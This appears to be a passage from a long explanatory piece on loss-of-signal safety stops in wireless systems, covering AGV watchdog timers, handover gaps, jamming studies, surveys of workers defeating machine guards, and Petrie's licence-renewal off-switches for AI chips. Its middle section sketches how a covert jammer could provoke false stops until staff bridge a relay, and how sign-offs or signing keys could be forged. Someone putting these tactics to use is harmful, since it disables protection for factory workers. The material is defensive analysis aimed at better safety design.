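Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) carry parts and materials around factories without a driver. Their radio links are usually better than a tractor's, and someone can walk over and restart a stopped vehicle. But AGVs share aisles with people all day, and they switch between radio access points as they cross a large hall. Each switch, called a handover, briefly interrupts the link, so an AGV can lose its signal many times a day even without jamming or gaps in coverage.

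### Protection on the vehicle and stops from the plant

Most of an AGV's protection is on board. ISO 3691-4 (*Industrial trucks*, 2023), the international standard for driverless trucks, defines a bumper as a device that signals the truck to stop when it touches something. A "virtual bumper", such as a laser scanner, works without contact and can also make the truck slow down or change its path. The standard also covers emergency stop buttons.

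These devices are connected to the brakes by wiring inside the vehicle. If the plant's radio network fails or is jammed, the scanner still detects a person in the aisle and the vehicle still stops.

Under ISO's braking rules, as summarised by ANSI, the American standards body, a truck's brakes should engage when its power supply fails or it loses control of its speed or steering. They should also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, so a truck whose scanner reaches 3 metres must drive slowly enough to stop within 3 metres. *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles* (Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä, 2023) reports that the 2020 edition of the ISO rules typically requires performance level d, the second highest of five, for the emergency stop and for any speed control that person detection relies on. Level d allows less than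 one dangerous failure in a million hours.

No clause heading in ISO 3691-4 concerns radio links, and the standard excludes remotely controlled trucks. EU law more clearly requires machines to stop when a link fails, because it bars autonomous mobile machinery from operating while a supervisory function it needs is inactive.

A factory also has to stop vehicles for reasons their own sensors can't detect. A worker at a press line may hit a stop button because a load is about to fall, or a fire alarm may require all traffic to halt. These stops have to reach the vehicle by radio. Kraus (2026), in *Safety Integration in Mobile Machines*, says that AGV manufacturers normally don't give anyone else access to the certified onboard safety system, so the plant's stop has to be added as an extra input. Kraus works for a company that sells a device for this purpose.

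A plant can stop a vehicle by sending it a command. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) describes a test vehicle with a radio tag that let a laptop track its position. When the vehicle entered a forbidden zone, the laptop sent it a "Stop" command over Wi-Fi. If the Wi-Fi had failed, the stop would presumably have failed too. Industrial safety protocols instead make the vehicle stop when it no longer receives a signal.

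### Safety messages over an untrusted network

Factories often send safety messages over the same network as everything else. Engineers call such a network a black channel because they design the safety system without assuming anything about how the network works. The network may lose, delay, repeat, reorder or damage any message, or deliver it to the wrong machine. Software in the plant's safety controller and on the vehicle does all the checking for these errors.

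In a typical cycle, the controller writes "run" or "stop" into a message and adds a sequence number and codes for the sender and receiver. It then calculates a checksum from the whole message and appends it. The vehicle repeats the calculation when the message arrives. If the checksum, codes and sequence number are all correct, the vehicle follows the command and restarts its watchdog timer. Otherwise, it discards the message and the timer keeps running. If the timer expires, the vehicle brakes to a standstill, its safe state.

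A gap in the sequence numbers shows that messages are missing only when a later message gets through. Continuous jamming blocks every message, so the watchdog timer alone has to stop the vehicle.

Wired safety systems use very short watchdog times, which are hard to meet over radio. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (Melnyk, Tesfay and colleagues, 2018) reports that their protocols need a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds, and that the watchdog time is typically below 30 milliseconds and sometimes below 10. The paper states that losing any safety message stops the machine, which is true of the tightest settings, such as a message every 8 milliseconds and a 10-millisecond watchdog. With a message every 4 milliseconds and a 30-millisecond watchdog, the machine stops only after seven losses in a row.

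Melnyk and colleagues also simulated two safety devices sharing a Wi-Fi network with 5 to 50 augmented-reality devices. Under Wi-Fi's usual rules, where each device waits for a free channel, the longest delay always exceeded the 8 milliseconds allowed. When the access point gave each device a turn and took account of the safety deadline, no safety message was late. A busy network can therefore cause false stops even if every message eventually arrives.

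In *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024) timed a stop signal on real equipment in a Hamburg laboratory. The signal went from an emergency stop button over IO-Link Wireless, a short-range factory radio for sensors and motors, then over a private 5G network to a controller, and back to the machine. The trip took 66.8 milliseconds on average and 113.5 at worst. Adding up the longest delay on each part of the path gave 149.6 milliseconds. In that time, an automated guided vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel 22 centimetres.

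A 30-millisecond watchdog that timed the whole exchange would expire every time on this equipment, even though the conditions were favourable. Nothing moved, and the nearest 5G antenna was in plain view about 7 metres away. Adding a safety protocol, which the 5G link did not yet carry, might increase the delay further.

### A stop button that changes base stations

Handovers cause much longer gaps. In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024) measured these gaps for an emergency stop that moves between production cells, on a robot or in a worker's hand. Each cell has its own IO-Link Wireless base station. A safety device may connect to only one base station at a time (*Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G*, 2022), so it must leave the old one before joining the new one.

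The researchers kept the equipment still, connecting one device to two base stations with shielded cables and using an attenuator to imitate distance. They used a computer in place of the plant's controller to command one base station to release the device and the other to accept it. They timed the gap with an oscilloscope 300 times at each signal strength.

The first test measured how long the device took to join a single base station. With a strong signal, it took 0.48 seconds on average and at most 0.51 seconds. Near the limit of reception, it took 2.9 seconds on average and at most 5.9 seconds. The safety protocol accounted for only about 25 milliseconds of the joining time.

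A full handover took about 0.1 seconds longer on average in good and moderate conditions, partly because the old connection had to close properly and partly because the two base stations shared the channels that devices use to join. With a weak signal (−80 dBm), 99% of handovers finished within 0.95 seconds. At moderate signal strength, a few took up to about 2.6 seconds.

The table applies these times to an AGV that is assumed to travel at 1.5 metres a second and brake evenly to a standstill in one second. Braking adds 0.75 metres.

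| Watchdog time | Effect of a handover | Travel before braking | Travel to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | Always a false stop | 0.05 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.5 s | Usually a false stop | 0.75 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 s | False stop in up to 1% of cases with a weak signal | 1.5 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 s | No false stop in the test | 4.5 m | 5.25 m |

A one-second watchdog that trips on one per cent of handovers could still cause a false stop somewhere in the plant every two and a half minutes, if each of 40 vehicles changes base stations once a minute at that signal strength. The test also can't show that three seconds would be enough, because one such vehicle would make the test's 300 handovers in only five hours.

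Pressing the button during a handover has no effect until the device joins the new base station or the watchdog expires. With a three-second watchdog, the vehicle could travel up to 4.5 metres before it began to brake.

Malm and colleagues suggest half a second, the limit in the European crane standard, as a starting point for autonomous machines when no better figure is available. On this equipment, a half-second limit would stop the vehicle at most handovers. But Malm and colleagues also accept that a machine may be able to drive safely without communication for a while, depending on how well it navigates and detects objects and on whether people are around. There is a good case for a watchdog timeout longer than half a second on an AGV with a dependable scanner. The case is weaker if the plant's emergency stop protects people from something the scanner cannot detect, such as a load that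 overhangs the vehicle.

Beuster and colleagues consider the system suitable where a short safety check after each change of production line is enough. For faster-moving uses, they suggest triggering the handover at a safe moment or in a safe place, or giving the device a second radio.

The test included no interference or jamming. An attacker may be able to exploit handover, because a device can join a base station only through the shared joining channels. A jammer that covered just those channels could probably cut off every device that tried to switch base stations, while leaving established connections working.

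### Eleven disconnections a day in a car factory

Bae, Shin and Paek (2025), in *Diagnosing AGV Wi-Fi Disconnection via dmesg Logs*, analysed three and a half months of logs, provided by the car maker Hyundai, from several dozen AGVs in a working factory. The AGVs used Wi-Fi 6 and dozens of evenly spaced access points. They had 1,131 disconnections lasting at least 3 seconds, or about eleven a day across all the vehicles. In a fleet of 40, that would be about one every four days for each vehicle.

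Only 331 of these disconnections had complete system logs. The researchers sorted them by hand according to the first thing that went wrong.

| What happened | Share | Average duration | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle failed to switch access points | 29% | 5.1 s | 24 s |
| It switched, but its software could not get the new access point's details | 24% | 5.2 s | 23 s |
| It switched, then ended the connection itself | 20% | 9.3 s | 30 s |
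| It switched, then the access point ended the connection | 14% | 5.4 s | 9 s |
| It ended the connection without trying to switch | 8% | 7.4 s | 26 s |
| The access point no longer accepted its authentication | 4% | 3.8 s | 5 s |
| Other faults without a switch | 2% | About 3 s | 4 s |

About 86% of the disconnections began with a handover from one access point to another, and in most of those the vehicle had switched successfully before it lost the connection. Many of the faults seem to lie in the vehicle's own Wi-Fi chip or software. Adding access points, the usual remedy for poor coverage, could therefore cause more disconnections because the vehicle would switch between them more often.

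Bae and colleagues counted disconnections rather than stops. They say that disconnections halt the vehicles, but they don't give the watchdog time or say how the vehicles restart. A watchdog set to less than 3 seconds would have tripped at all 1,131 disconnections, and also during shorter gaps that the study left out. A six-second watchdog would have cut the number to about 181, but an AGV moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 9 metres in that time. Avoiding a stop during the longest gap would require a watchdog of more than 30 seconds, in which the AGV would travel more than 45 metres. A plant with gaps like these has to repair the handovers, because no reasonable watchdog time is long enough to outlast them all.

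An attack would also be hard to recognise from the logs. In 14% of cases, the vehicle recorded that the access point had ended the connection. A forged disconnection message would leave much the same record on a network that doesn't authenticate such messages. A factory that already has eleven disconnections a day would probably not investigate one more. Nothing in the study suggests an attack, and the handover faults are enough to explain the disconnections.

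### Jamming a simulated bottling plant

In *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RWTH Aachen University simulate deliberate jamming of a bottling line rather than a vehicle. The sensors, valves, conveyor motor and two controllers in their virtual plant communicate over 5G. If no sensor readings arrive for a set time, the controllers close the valves and stop the conveyor.

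The researchers first added noise to imitate ordinary interference from another device on the same frequency. Some messages arrived late or not at all, but the sensors reported so often that the process ran normally, with no false stops.

The simulated jammer stood outside the building and transmitted in short bursts that covered about half of the run. The conveyor normally stands still 55% of the time while bottles fill. As the jamming grew stronger, lost messages triggered the safety shutdown and the time standing still rose to 80%, so the conveyor moved for less than half its usual time. If the line had halted during every burst and recovered at once, it would have stood still about 77.5% of the time, so the jammer stopped the process for only a little longer than it was transmitting.

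A directional jammer reached the 80% figure at about 30 dBm (1 watt), while one that transmitted in all directions needed about 55 dBm (more than 300 watts). Lenz and colleagues describe this as half the power, but the dBm scale is logarithmic. A 1-watt transmitter is small enough to carry and much harder to trace.

The same simulation shows that a process can go wrong before the timeout ends. In a separate attack, an insider blocked all messages from a controller for limited periods, so valves did not receive their commands. Liquid spilled twice, on the wired network as well as on 5G. Only the longest of these attacks lasted long enough to trigger the safety shutdown.

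The shutdown itself may also have a flaw. As the researchers describe it, the controllers detect the loss of signal, but the valves and the motor receive their commands over the same 5G network. If a jammer blocked that network completely, a command to close a valve might not arrive. A timer in each valve and in the motor would remove the problem, for the same reason that the robotic trash barrels needed a watchdog on the motor controller. An AGV avoids this problem if its watchdog and brakes are both on board.

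### One stopped vehicle or a stopped plant

The best figures on how false stops affect a factory also come from a simulation. *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models* (Cañete-Martín, Gómez-Jerez and colleagues, 2024) models a plant where two AGVs carry steel sheets from a warehouse to three press lines that make car doors. To avoid collisions, the first AGV sends its position to the second every second over 5G. The second AGV stops if it misses three messages in a row and drives on after receiving five in a row.

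The researchers tried two locations for the 5G base station and two ways of encoding the messages, one that was more robust and one that used less radio spectrum. They reported lost production only for the encoding that used less spectrum.

| Base station and encoding | Messages lost | Average time between stops | Time stopped | Production lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A, robust | 10.5% | 25 min | 1.2% | Not reported |
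| Position A, economical | 20.6% | 5.5 min | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Position B, robust | 4.1% | 200 min | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Position B, economical | 9.8% | 15 min | 2.7% | 2.1% |

At position A, switching to the economical encoding doubled the losses but multiplied the stopped time by ten. Each stop then lasted about 40 seconds on average, although five seconds of good reception would have ended it. This is probably because the vehicle stops where the signal is poor and has to wait there for it to improve. Position B was better because it was closer to the area where the vehicles collect the steel and spend much of their time.

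One AGV stood still 12.2% of the time, but the plant lost only 5.9% of its production, because the other AGV kept working and the presses did not depend on every delivery arriving on time. If each lost signal had stopped both vehicles and the presses, the plant would have lost about 12% of its production, and more if the presses were slow to restart.

The difference is much larger in a plant with many vehicles. Suppose the car factory had 40 AGVs and ran day and night, and each of the 1,131 disconnections caused a five-minute stop. If only the disconnected vehicle stopped, the fleet would lose about 94 vehicle-hours, or less than 0.1% of its working time, whereas stopping the whole plant each time would lose 94 hours of production, or nearly 4%.

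When a vehicle loses its wireless link, it makes sense to stop only that vehicle, as long as it doesn't block an aisle and other vehicles can still determine its position. When someone presses an emergency button, stopping the whole area is worth the lost production, because that person has seen a hazard and may not know which machines are involved.

A jammer strong enough to cover the hall removes this advantage, because every AGV loses its link and stops at once. Production line machines on wired networks can keep working only until they use up the parts beside them, but this gives the plant some time to find the transmitter.

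## What repeated false stops lead to, and how designers reduce them

People who keep losing time to false stops may try to bypass the emergency stop. On a wireless one, they could run a wire across the receiver's relay contacts, so that the machine runs whether or not heartbeats arrive. Sunderman and colleagues warned of such bypassing on mine conveyors, but nobody appears to have surveyed it for wireless stops. The best evidence on bypassing concerns guards and switches on factory machines.

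### How often people defeat machine guards

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers' federation, now part of DGUV, reports a survey of 940 people. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were attending safety courses. On average, respondents estimated that 14% of the protective devices on machines were permanently defeated and another 23% temporarily, a total of almost 37%. Safety specialists put the total at about 32%.

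These figures are opinions, which differed widely. For permanently defeated devices, the standard deviation was 14.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average. Three of the researchers, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), argue in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* that 940 replies allow valid estimates. A large sample averages out individual errors but can't correct a bias that many respondents share, such as remembering the worst plants most clearly.

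Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire on 202 machines where they had found a defeated device or staff had pointed one out. Because the sample included only such machines, it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. In 73% of the descriptions, someone had tampered with the switch that detects whether a guard is closed. Defeating the device took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases needed no special tool or purchase.

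A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 replies between 2020 and 2022 through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6%.

The earlier survey's 37% is the share of devices defeated, while the later survey's 27% is the share of machines with at least one defeated device, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If each machine has three devices, and each device has an independent 10% chance of being defeated, 27% of machines will have at least one defeated device. The share of devices defeated may therefore have fallen far below 27%, although the later survey also covered more industries and recruited its respondents differently.

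### Whether false stops are the reason

Apfeld and colleagues asked the 940 people why anyone defeats protective devices. They sorted the answers into 1,605 reasons.

| Reason | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time or working faster | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or performance | 226 | 14% |
| Ignoring, underestimating or not knowing the danger | 179 | 11% |
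| Poor ergonomics of the machine or device | 177 | 11% |
| Making certain operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
| Making the work simpler or easier | 122 | 8% |
| Raising production | 118 | 7% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

The categories don't include false stops. Some people's complaints about needless stops may have been counted under "saving time", but the table can't show how many people had them in mind.

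Respondents to the questionnaire on the 202 machines rated how strongly the device interrupted the work or the machine's process, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). The average was 1.98, the fourth highest of ten complaints. Restricting the view of the work had the highest average, at 2.6. The rating for interruptions doesn't isolate false stops, because a guard that correctly halts the machine when someone opens it also interrupts the work.

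Older research gives interruptions more weight. Apfeld and colleagues cite studies of 60 accidents, which found that people defeated devices mainly because these interrupted the task or made it physically harder. But the studies relied on reports written after the accidents, and they also don't show whether the interruptions were necessary.

A safety manager at Audi told the researchers that workers had used a dummy plug to bypass the guard behind some older presses, so that they could clear scrap metal without halting production. These would not have been false stops, but the workers wanted to avoid the lost time. The manager added that newer automated presses run more reliably, so workers no longer have this reason to bypass the guard.

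*Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* describes a two-year British study of computer-controlled machine tools. The Health and Safety Laboratory, which ran the study, also identified poor machine design as a major influence on operators' defeating of interlocks. Operators often considered the guards impractical and a hindrance to their work.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that people bypass protective devices that slow them down or get in their way. False stops also slow people down, so they probably lead staff to bypass the device too. This is an inference, because none of these studies compares how often machines stop falsely with how often staff bypass the device.

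False stops may be especially damaging. In DGUV's later survey, 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV explains that these devices generally hinder work less than guards do. A wireless stop on a good link hinders work just as little, but frequent false stops would remove that advantage.

### How a jammer could exploit this

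Suppose an attacker hides a small transmitter near a machine with a half-second timeout and switches it on for one second at irregular times. Each burst stops the machine, and someone has to check and restart it. If this takes five minutes, three stops add up to 15 minutes of lost time, more than people in the German study needed on average to defeat a guard.

Maintenance staff may change the handset's battery and test the link while the jammer is silent. Everything works, so they conclude that the receiver is unreliable. Under pressure to keep production going, someone bridges its relay contacts. The wireless stop no longer works even when the attacker switches off the jammer, and the next person to press the button in an emergency may not know this.

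Staff could also disable only the response to a lost signal and keep the response to the button. This turns the design into a commanded stop, which a jammer can block. Some receivers may make the change easy. *Wireless Emergency Stop Systems* (Stagg, 2022), a patent owned by the remote-control maker Cattron, describes a receiver that can have separate relays for a pressed button and for lost communication.

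No documented case of this attack seems to exist. The closest parallel is Incident Report 286, in which the regulator thought earlier communication problems may have desensitised staff, but nobody had jammed those trucks. An attacker also can't control the staff, who might respond by calling the manufacturer, finding the transmitter or going back to a wired button.

Managers' attitudes probably matter a great deal. In DGUV's later survey, the estimated share of machines with a defeated safeguard was 33% in companies whose managers tolerated the practice and 22.9% in those whose managers did not. The correlation doesn't prove that tolerance causes the practice, since machines that are awkward to use could encourage both.

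One response is to make bypassing harder. Two employees of Euchner, which sells tamper-resistant safety switches, comment in the German study that trying to make devices completely tamper-proof is a hopeless race against operators' creativity. Their view is persuasive because it runs against their company's commercial interest. A test press at the start of each shift would at least reveal a bridged relay, though it adds one planned stop. Otherwise, it makes more sense to reduce the number of false stops and the time lost to each.

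### Longer timeouts and a second radio band

A longer timeout is the easiest way to reduce accidental false stops, but it lets the machine travel farther before braking when the signal is lost. A deliberate jammer can still trigger a stop by transmitting for longer.

A second radio band helps when the problem affects only one band. Suppose a machine has 20 false stops a week, 12 from interference on one band and eight from flat batteries or workers walking out of range. A second band could prevent only the 12 caused by interference. As on the Athena robot, the extra link makes jamming harder but forgery easier. It also requires another radio and antenna at each end and uses more battery power.

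Stagg's patent suggests using two channels at once to resist interference. Using two channels in one band is cheaper than using two bands, but one broadband jammer can block both channels.

### Slowing down before stopping

A machine can respond to a lost signal in two steps, slowing down soon after the loss and stopping only if the signal does not return. The figures in the table are for a vehicle that travels at 5 metres a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. In the two-step design, the vehicle first slows to 0.5 metres a second.

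| Response to lost heartbeats | Distance from last heartbeat to standstill | Silence needed to stop the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.5 s |
| Stop after 3 s | 20 m | 3 s |
| Slow down after 0.5 s, stop after 3 s | 7.9 m | 3 s |

The two-step vehicle tolerates a signal loss six times as long as a vehicle that stops after half a second, yet it travels only about 40 centimetres further. It does most of its braking in the first step and then moves at only half a metre a second, so the remaining wait adds little distance.

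A one-second burst of jamming would then only slow the vehicle down, and nobody would have to restart it. An attacker could still stop it by transmitting for three seconds, or delay its work with repeated short bursts.

Slowing the vehicle when the signal is lost, rather than stopping it at once, requires a speed control dependable enough to protect people. The vehicle also keeps moving for longer, and pressing the stop button has no effect while the link is down. The method suits vehicles better than presses, saws or conveyors, because slow movement can be as bad as fast movement for someone already caught in a machine.

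### Telling a departing worker from a lost link

Some false stops happen because a worker finishes a task and walks away with the handset, so the receiver loses the link even without interference. If ten workers each do this four times a shift, the machine stops 40 times.

Stagg's patent solves this with a deliberate sign-off. A worker joins by holding a button on the handset for at least half a second while in range of the receiver. From then on, the machine stops if the receiver loses that handset's heartbeats. To leave, the worker holds a button for about three seconds, and the receiver removes the handset from its list without stopping the machine. The sign-off must not use the emergency stop button, so that nobody confuses the two.

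The drawback of Stagg's basic design is that the machine can run with no wireless stop at all, because the relays stay closed when no handsets are connected and the receiver has no internal fault. A worker who forgets to connect a handset gets no protection and may not notice. The patent's remedy is to let the machine run only while a minimum number of handsets are connected. With a minimum of one, the machine would stop when the last worker signed off.

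An attacker could also forge a sign-off, and the receiver would then stop expecting heartbeats from a handset that someone is still carrying. The attacker could jam that handset without stopping the machine, and the handset's stop button would no longer work. The sign-off therefore needs at least as much protection against forgery as the heartbeats. The handset should also sound an alarm if the receiver no longer lists it.

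### Detecting a jammer and restarting

Measuring the radio power on the receiver's channel can help show why heartbeats have stopped. The channel is quiet when the handset has a flat battery or is too far away, whereas a jammer or a busy Wi-Fi network produces high power with few valid messages. If the receiver records the power at each stop, a high reading gives maintenance staff a reason to look for an interfering transmitter instead of blaming the equipment and bypassing it.

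Jamming detection adds cost and produces false alarms near busy networks. It can also miss very short bursts and forged disconnection messages because they add little radio power. A system with detection must never keep the machine running through a suspected attack, because an attacker could then disable the stop by jamming it.

Requiring a manual restart after inspection protects anyone near the machine, but the delay gives people more reason to bypass the system. In DGUV's later survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, more than named any other task. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes much of this tampering to machines that offer no safe way to do such work.

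For wireless stops, this suggests making recovery quick without skipping the inspection. The receiver could show which handset lost contact, so staff know where to look. A cable socket for the handset would let people keep working safely while the radio is unusable, although the cable would keep them close to the machine and wouldn't suit a driverless vehicle.

### When standing still is dangerous

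Some machines are unsafe when they stop. A drone falls if its motors switch off. A fan that clears gas from a tunnel has to keep turning, and a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause a collision.

Designers can choose a safe state other than an immediate stop for such machines. When the signal is lost, a drone can land and a car can pull over. The machine has to do this without relying on radio, which usually means better sensors and more testing. For example, a drone that flies home by satellite positioning may fail if the attacker jams that signal too.

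If a machine's safe state is to keep running, as a fan's may be, jamming prevents a remote stop just as it does in a design that relies on a stop command. Such a machine also needs a wired stop button or an operator beside it.

In August 2023, about ten driverless Cruise taxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed a large event, which it said had strained the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars. By the company's own account, then, the link was slow rather than completely lost. A car that can pull over without remote help would avoid most of the obstruction, but on a crowded street it may have to travel some distance first, and nobody can stop it by radio during that time.

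## AI chips that stop without a renewed licence

Chip designers could apply the same principle to the processors that train and run AI models. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that computes only while it holds a licence from an outside authority, such as a regulator, and has to keep renewing that licence. Each renewal acts as a heartbeat signal, although days may pass between renewals rather than tenths of a second.

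Petrie chose a loss-of-signal stop because a stop that relies on a command would fail against the people he most wants to stop. Someone who has stolen or smuggled chips can hide them, shield the building or keep them off the internet, so that an "off" message never arrives. Unplugging a network cable is an easy way to jam the signal, but if the chips need regular licences, it leads to a stop.

A chip smuggler is also in a stronger position than someone with a transmitter outside a mine, because the smuggler has the chip on a workbench and months to study it. Most of Petrie's design therefore deals with tampering.

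### Thousands of small switches

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a simple operation the chip needs, known as its essential logic. One block might add numbers, and another might route data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. A block stops performing its operation when its permission runs out, and the chip can then no longer compute correctly.

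To run a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of these blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie points out that the features of modern AI chips are finer than most circuit-editing tools can resolve.

The blocks would be small. Checking a licence's signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, so Petrie estimates that each block would need 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The design has not been tested in a chip, and the estimates rest on published circuits. New hardware would take years to design and longer to replace the chips already in use.

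The redundancy forces an attacker to defeat thousands of blocks, but it also makes false stops more likely, because a single faulty block could ruin a legitimate owner's results. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a failed block. Petrie acknowledges the risk and expects the methods that chip designers already use for other components to keep it low.

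### One renewal

When the chip powers on, each block sets its usage allowance (the number of operations it may still perform) to zero and generates a nonce, a random number used only once. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key, and the controller passes the licences back to the blocks.

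Each block has the matching public key built into its circuit. It checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence is for its current nonce. If both checks pass, the block raises its allowance by a set amount. Every operation then lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts its essential logic until another licence arrives. Because the block stores only the public key, taking the chip apart wouldn't help anyone sign licences.

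The block rejects Monday's licence if the owner resubmits it on Tuesday, because the block has a new nonce by then. A driverless vehicle can reject old heartbeats in a similar way.

The owner could also restart the chip repeatedly, hoping that an old nonce comes up, but with 128-bit nonces this is almost certain to fail. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. His inputs (a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, two licences a day for five years) give only about a tenth as many licences, which makes a match about ten times less likely.

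The scheme depends on the nonces being random. An attacker who could make the generator repeat earlier nonces could reuse old licences. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness and adding some blocks that form the nonce from their own identity and a counter in permanent memory.

### When licences stop arriving

Petrie lists network disruption among the attacks on his system. An attacker who cuts a data centre's connection to the authority, or brings down the authority's servers, can stop legitimate chips once their allowances run out. Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days, which leaves time for repairs, and letting owners send nonces and receive licences by another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device.

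Carrying them looks practical. If 100,000 chips have 10,000 blocks each, their nonces, at 16 bytes each, total 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The signed licences would take up a few times more space.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip. For example, a chip that runs constantly might renew its licence every 12 hours, with each renewal topping its allowance up to three days of work. If the authority withholds the next licence, the chip stops three days after its last renewal. Even an outage that begins just before a renewal, when the chip has about 60 hours left, will not stop the chip if it ends within that time.

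If a chip's full allowance lasts for a time L and the chip renews it at intervals of R, withholding renewal can take up to L to stop the chip, and it keeps running through any outage shorter than L − R.

| Full allowance | Renewal interval | Longest wait for a stop | Outage the chip always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 3 days | 12 hours | 3 days | 2.5 days |
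| 3 days | 1 hour | 3 days | 2 days 23 hours |
| 30 days | 12 hours | 30 days | 29.5 days |

Renewing the licence more often protects only a little against an outage. Most of the protection comes from a larger allowance, which has the same drawback as a longer watchdog timeout. Each extra day of allowance also lets a stolen chip or a dangerous training run continue for another day.

The example has to assume a three-day cap because Petrie's blocks add each licence to whatever allowance remains. Without the cap, a chip that received a three-day licence every 12 hours would gain two and a half days of reserve each time. After ten days it could run for about seven weeks without another licence. To prevent this, the authority would have to make routine licences smaller, or the blocks would need a limit on how much allowance they can hold.

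Petrie's blocks also count operations rather than hours, so an owner who ran a chip at half its normal rate could make a three-day allowance last six days.

An attack on licensing could have a much wider effect than a jammer outside one factory. If a single authority licensed all the chips in the example, blocking its licences for three days would stop every one, unless the owners got licences another way. The first chips would stop after 60 hours and the last after 72.

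### Power cuts during an outage

Every block resets its allowance to zero at power-on, so a chip that restarts during a network outage can't compute until it gets a new licence, even if it had almost three days of its grace period left. Petrie does not include a restart during an outage in his list of attacks, but this result follows from his rules.

A single storm could bring down both power lines and network cables. An attacker could also cut the network and then briefly interrupt the power, which would stop the chips at once instead of days later. Backup power or a second route for licences would help. Spare licences would be useless to blocks with random nonces, because these blocks generate new nonces when they restart. A block that uses a counter has a predictable next nonce, so it could accept a licence that the authority had signed in advance. But an authority that handed out many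 spares could no longer stop the chip quickly.

One of Petrie's defences might cause the same problem by accident. Attackers sometimes disturb a chip's voltage for an instant to make it skip a security check. Petrie suggests circuits that detect this and reset the allowance, but an ordinary power supply fault might also trigger them.

Restarts would also weaken a backup design that uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a licence must contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years. At worst, these reveal half the secret to the owner, who would then need about a year to forge a licence at one guess a second. If the chip restarted every week and needed a new licence each time, the owner would see 260 licences over those five years and learn roughly 73% of the secret. Forging a licence would then take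 a few hours.

### The firmware version

An earlier design handles power cuts better. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence check in firmware, the built-in software that a chip loads when it starts. Manufacturers could add the check to chips they had already sold. Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their colleagues had proposed the general idea, known as offline licensing, in two reports earlier that year.

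Each licence covers one chip for a set number of clock cycles and has an identification number. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than those of all the licences the chip has used before, so it doesn't need a nonce. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or nearly eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

The chip could store several licences and load the next one after a restart, so a power cut would waste only the unused part of the current licence. But owners could stockpile licences and keep computing long after a regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for proof, signed by the chip, that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

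The chip also needs secure memory to record which licences it has used, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit and 100 bits had to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, so withholding the next one could take up to that long to stop the chip.

Petrie estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Judging by Nvidia's documentation, he thought the H100 already had the essential security features, but he could not tell how much spare secure memory it had. The main weakness of the firmware design is that a skilled attacker with the right equipment may need to defeat only one physical mechanism on each chip. The 2025 design is meant to fix this by using thousands of blocks.

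### Destroyed and stolen keys

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authority's signing key, nobody could issue another licence and the chips would stop permanently. To prevent this, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, inside certified devices built to protect keys.

A thief with the private key, by contrast, can sign unlimited licences, so the chips keep running whatever the authority decides, much as forged heartbeats keep a vehicle moving. A stolen key would be difficult to replace in the 2025 design because the matching public key is permanently built into the circuit. The firmware version stores the regulator's key in the firmware, so an update could presumably replace it, but chip owners would have to install the update. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

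Backups of the signing key protect against loss but give thieves more copies to steal. A quorum, in which several parties must sign each licence, avoids relying on one key. If any two of three parties can issue a licence, a thief needs two keys, and the chips still get licences after one key is lost. If all three must sign, a thief needs all three keys, but one lost key or one refusal would stop every chip.

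### Who may withhold a licence

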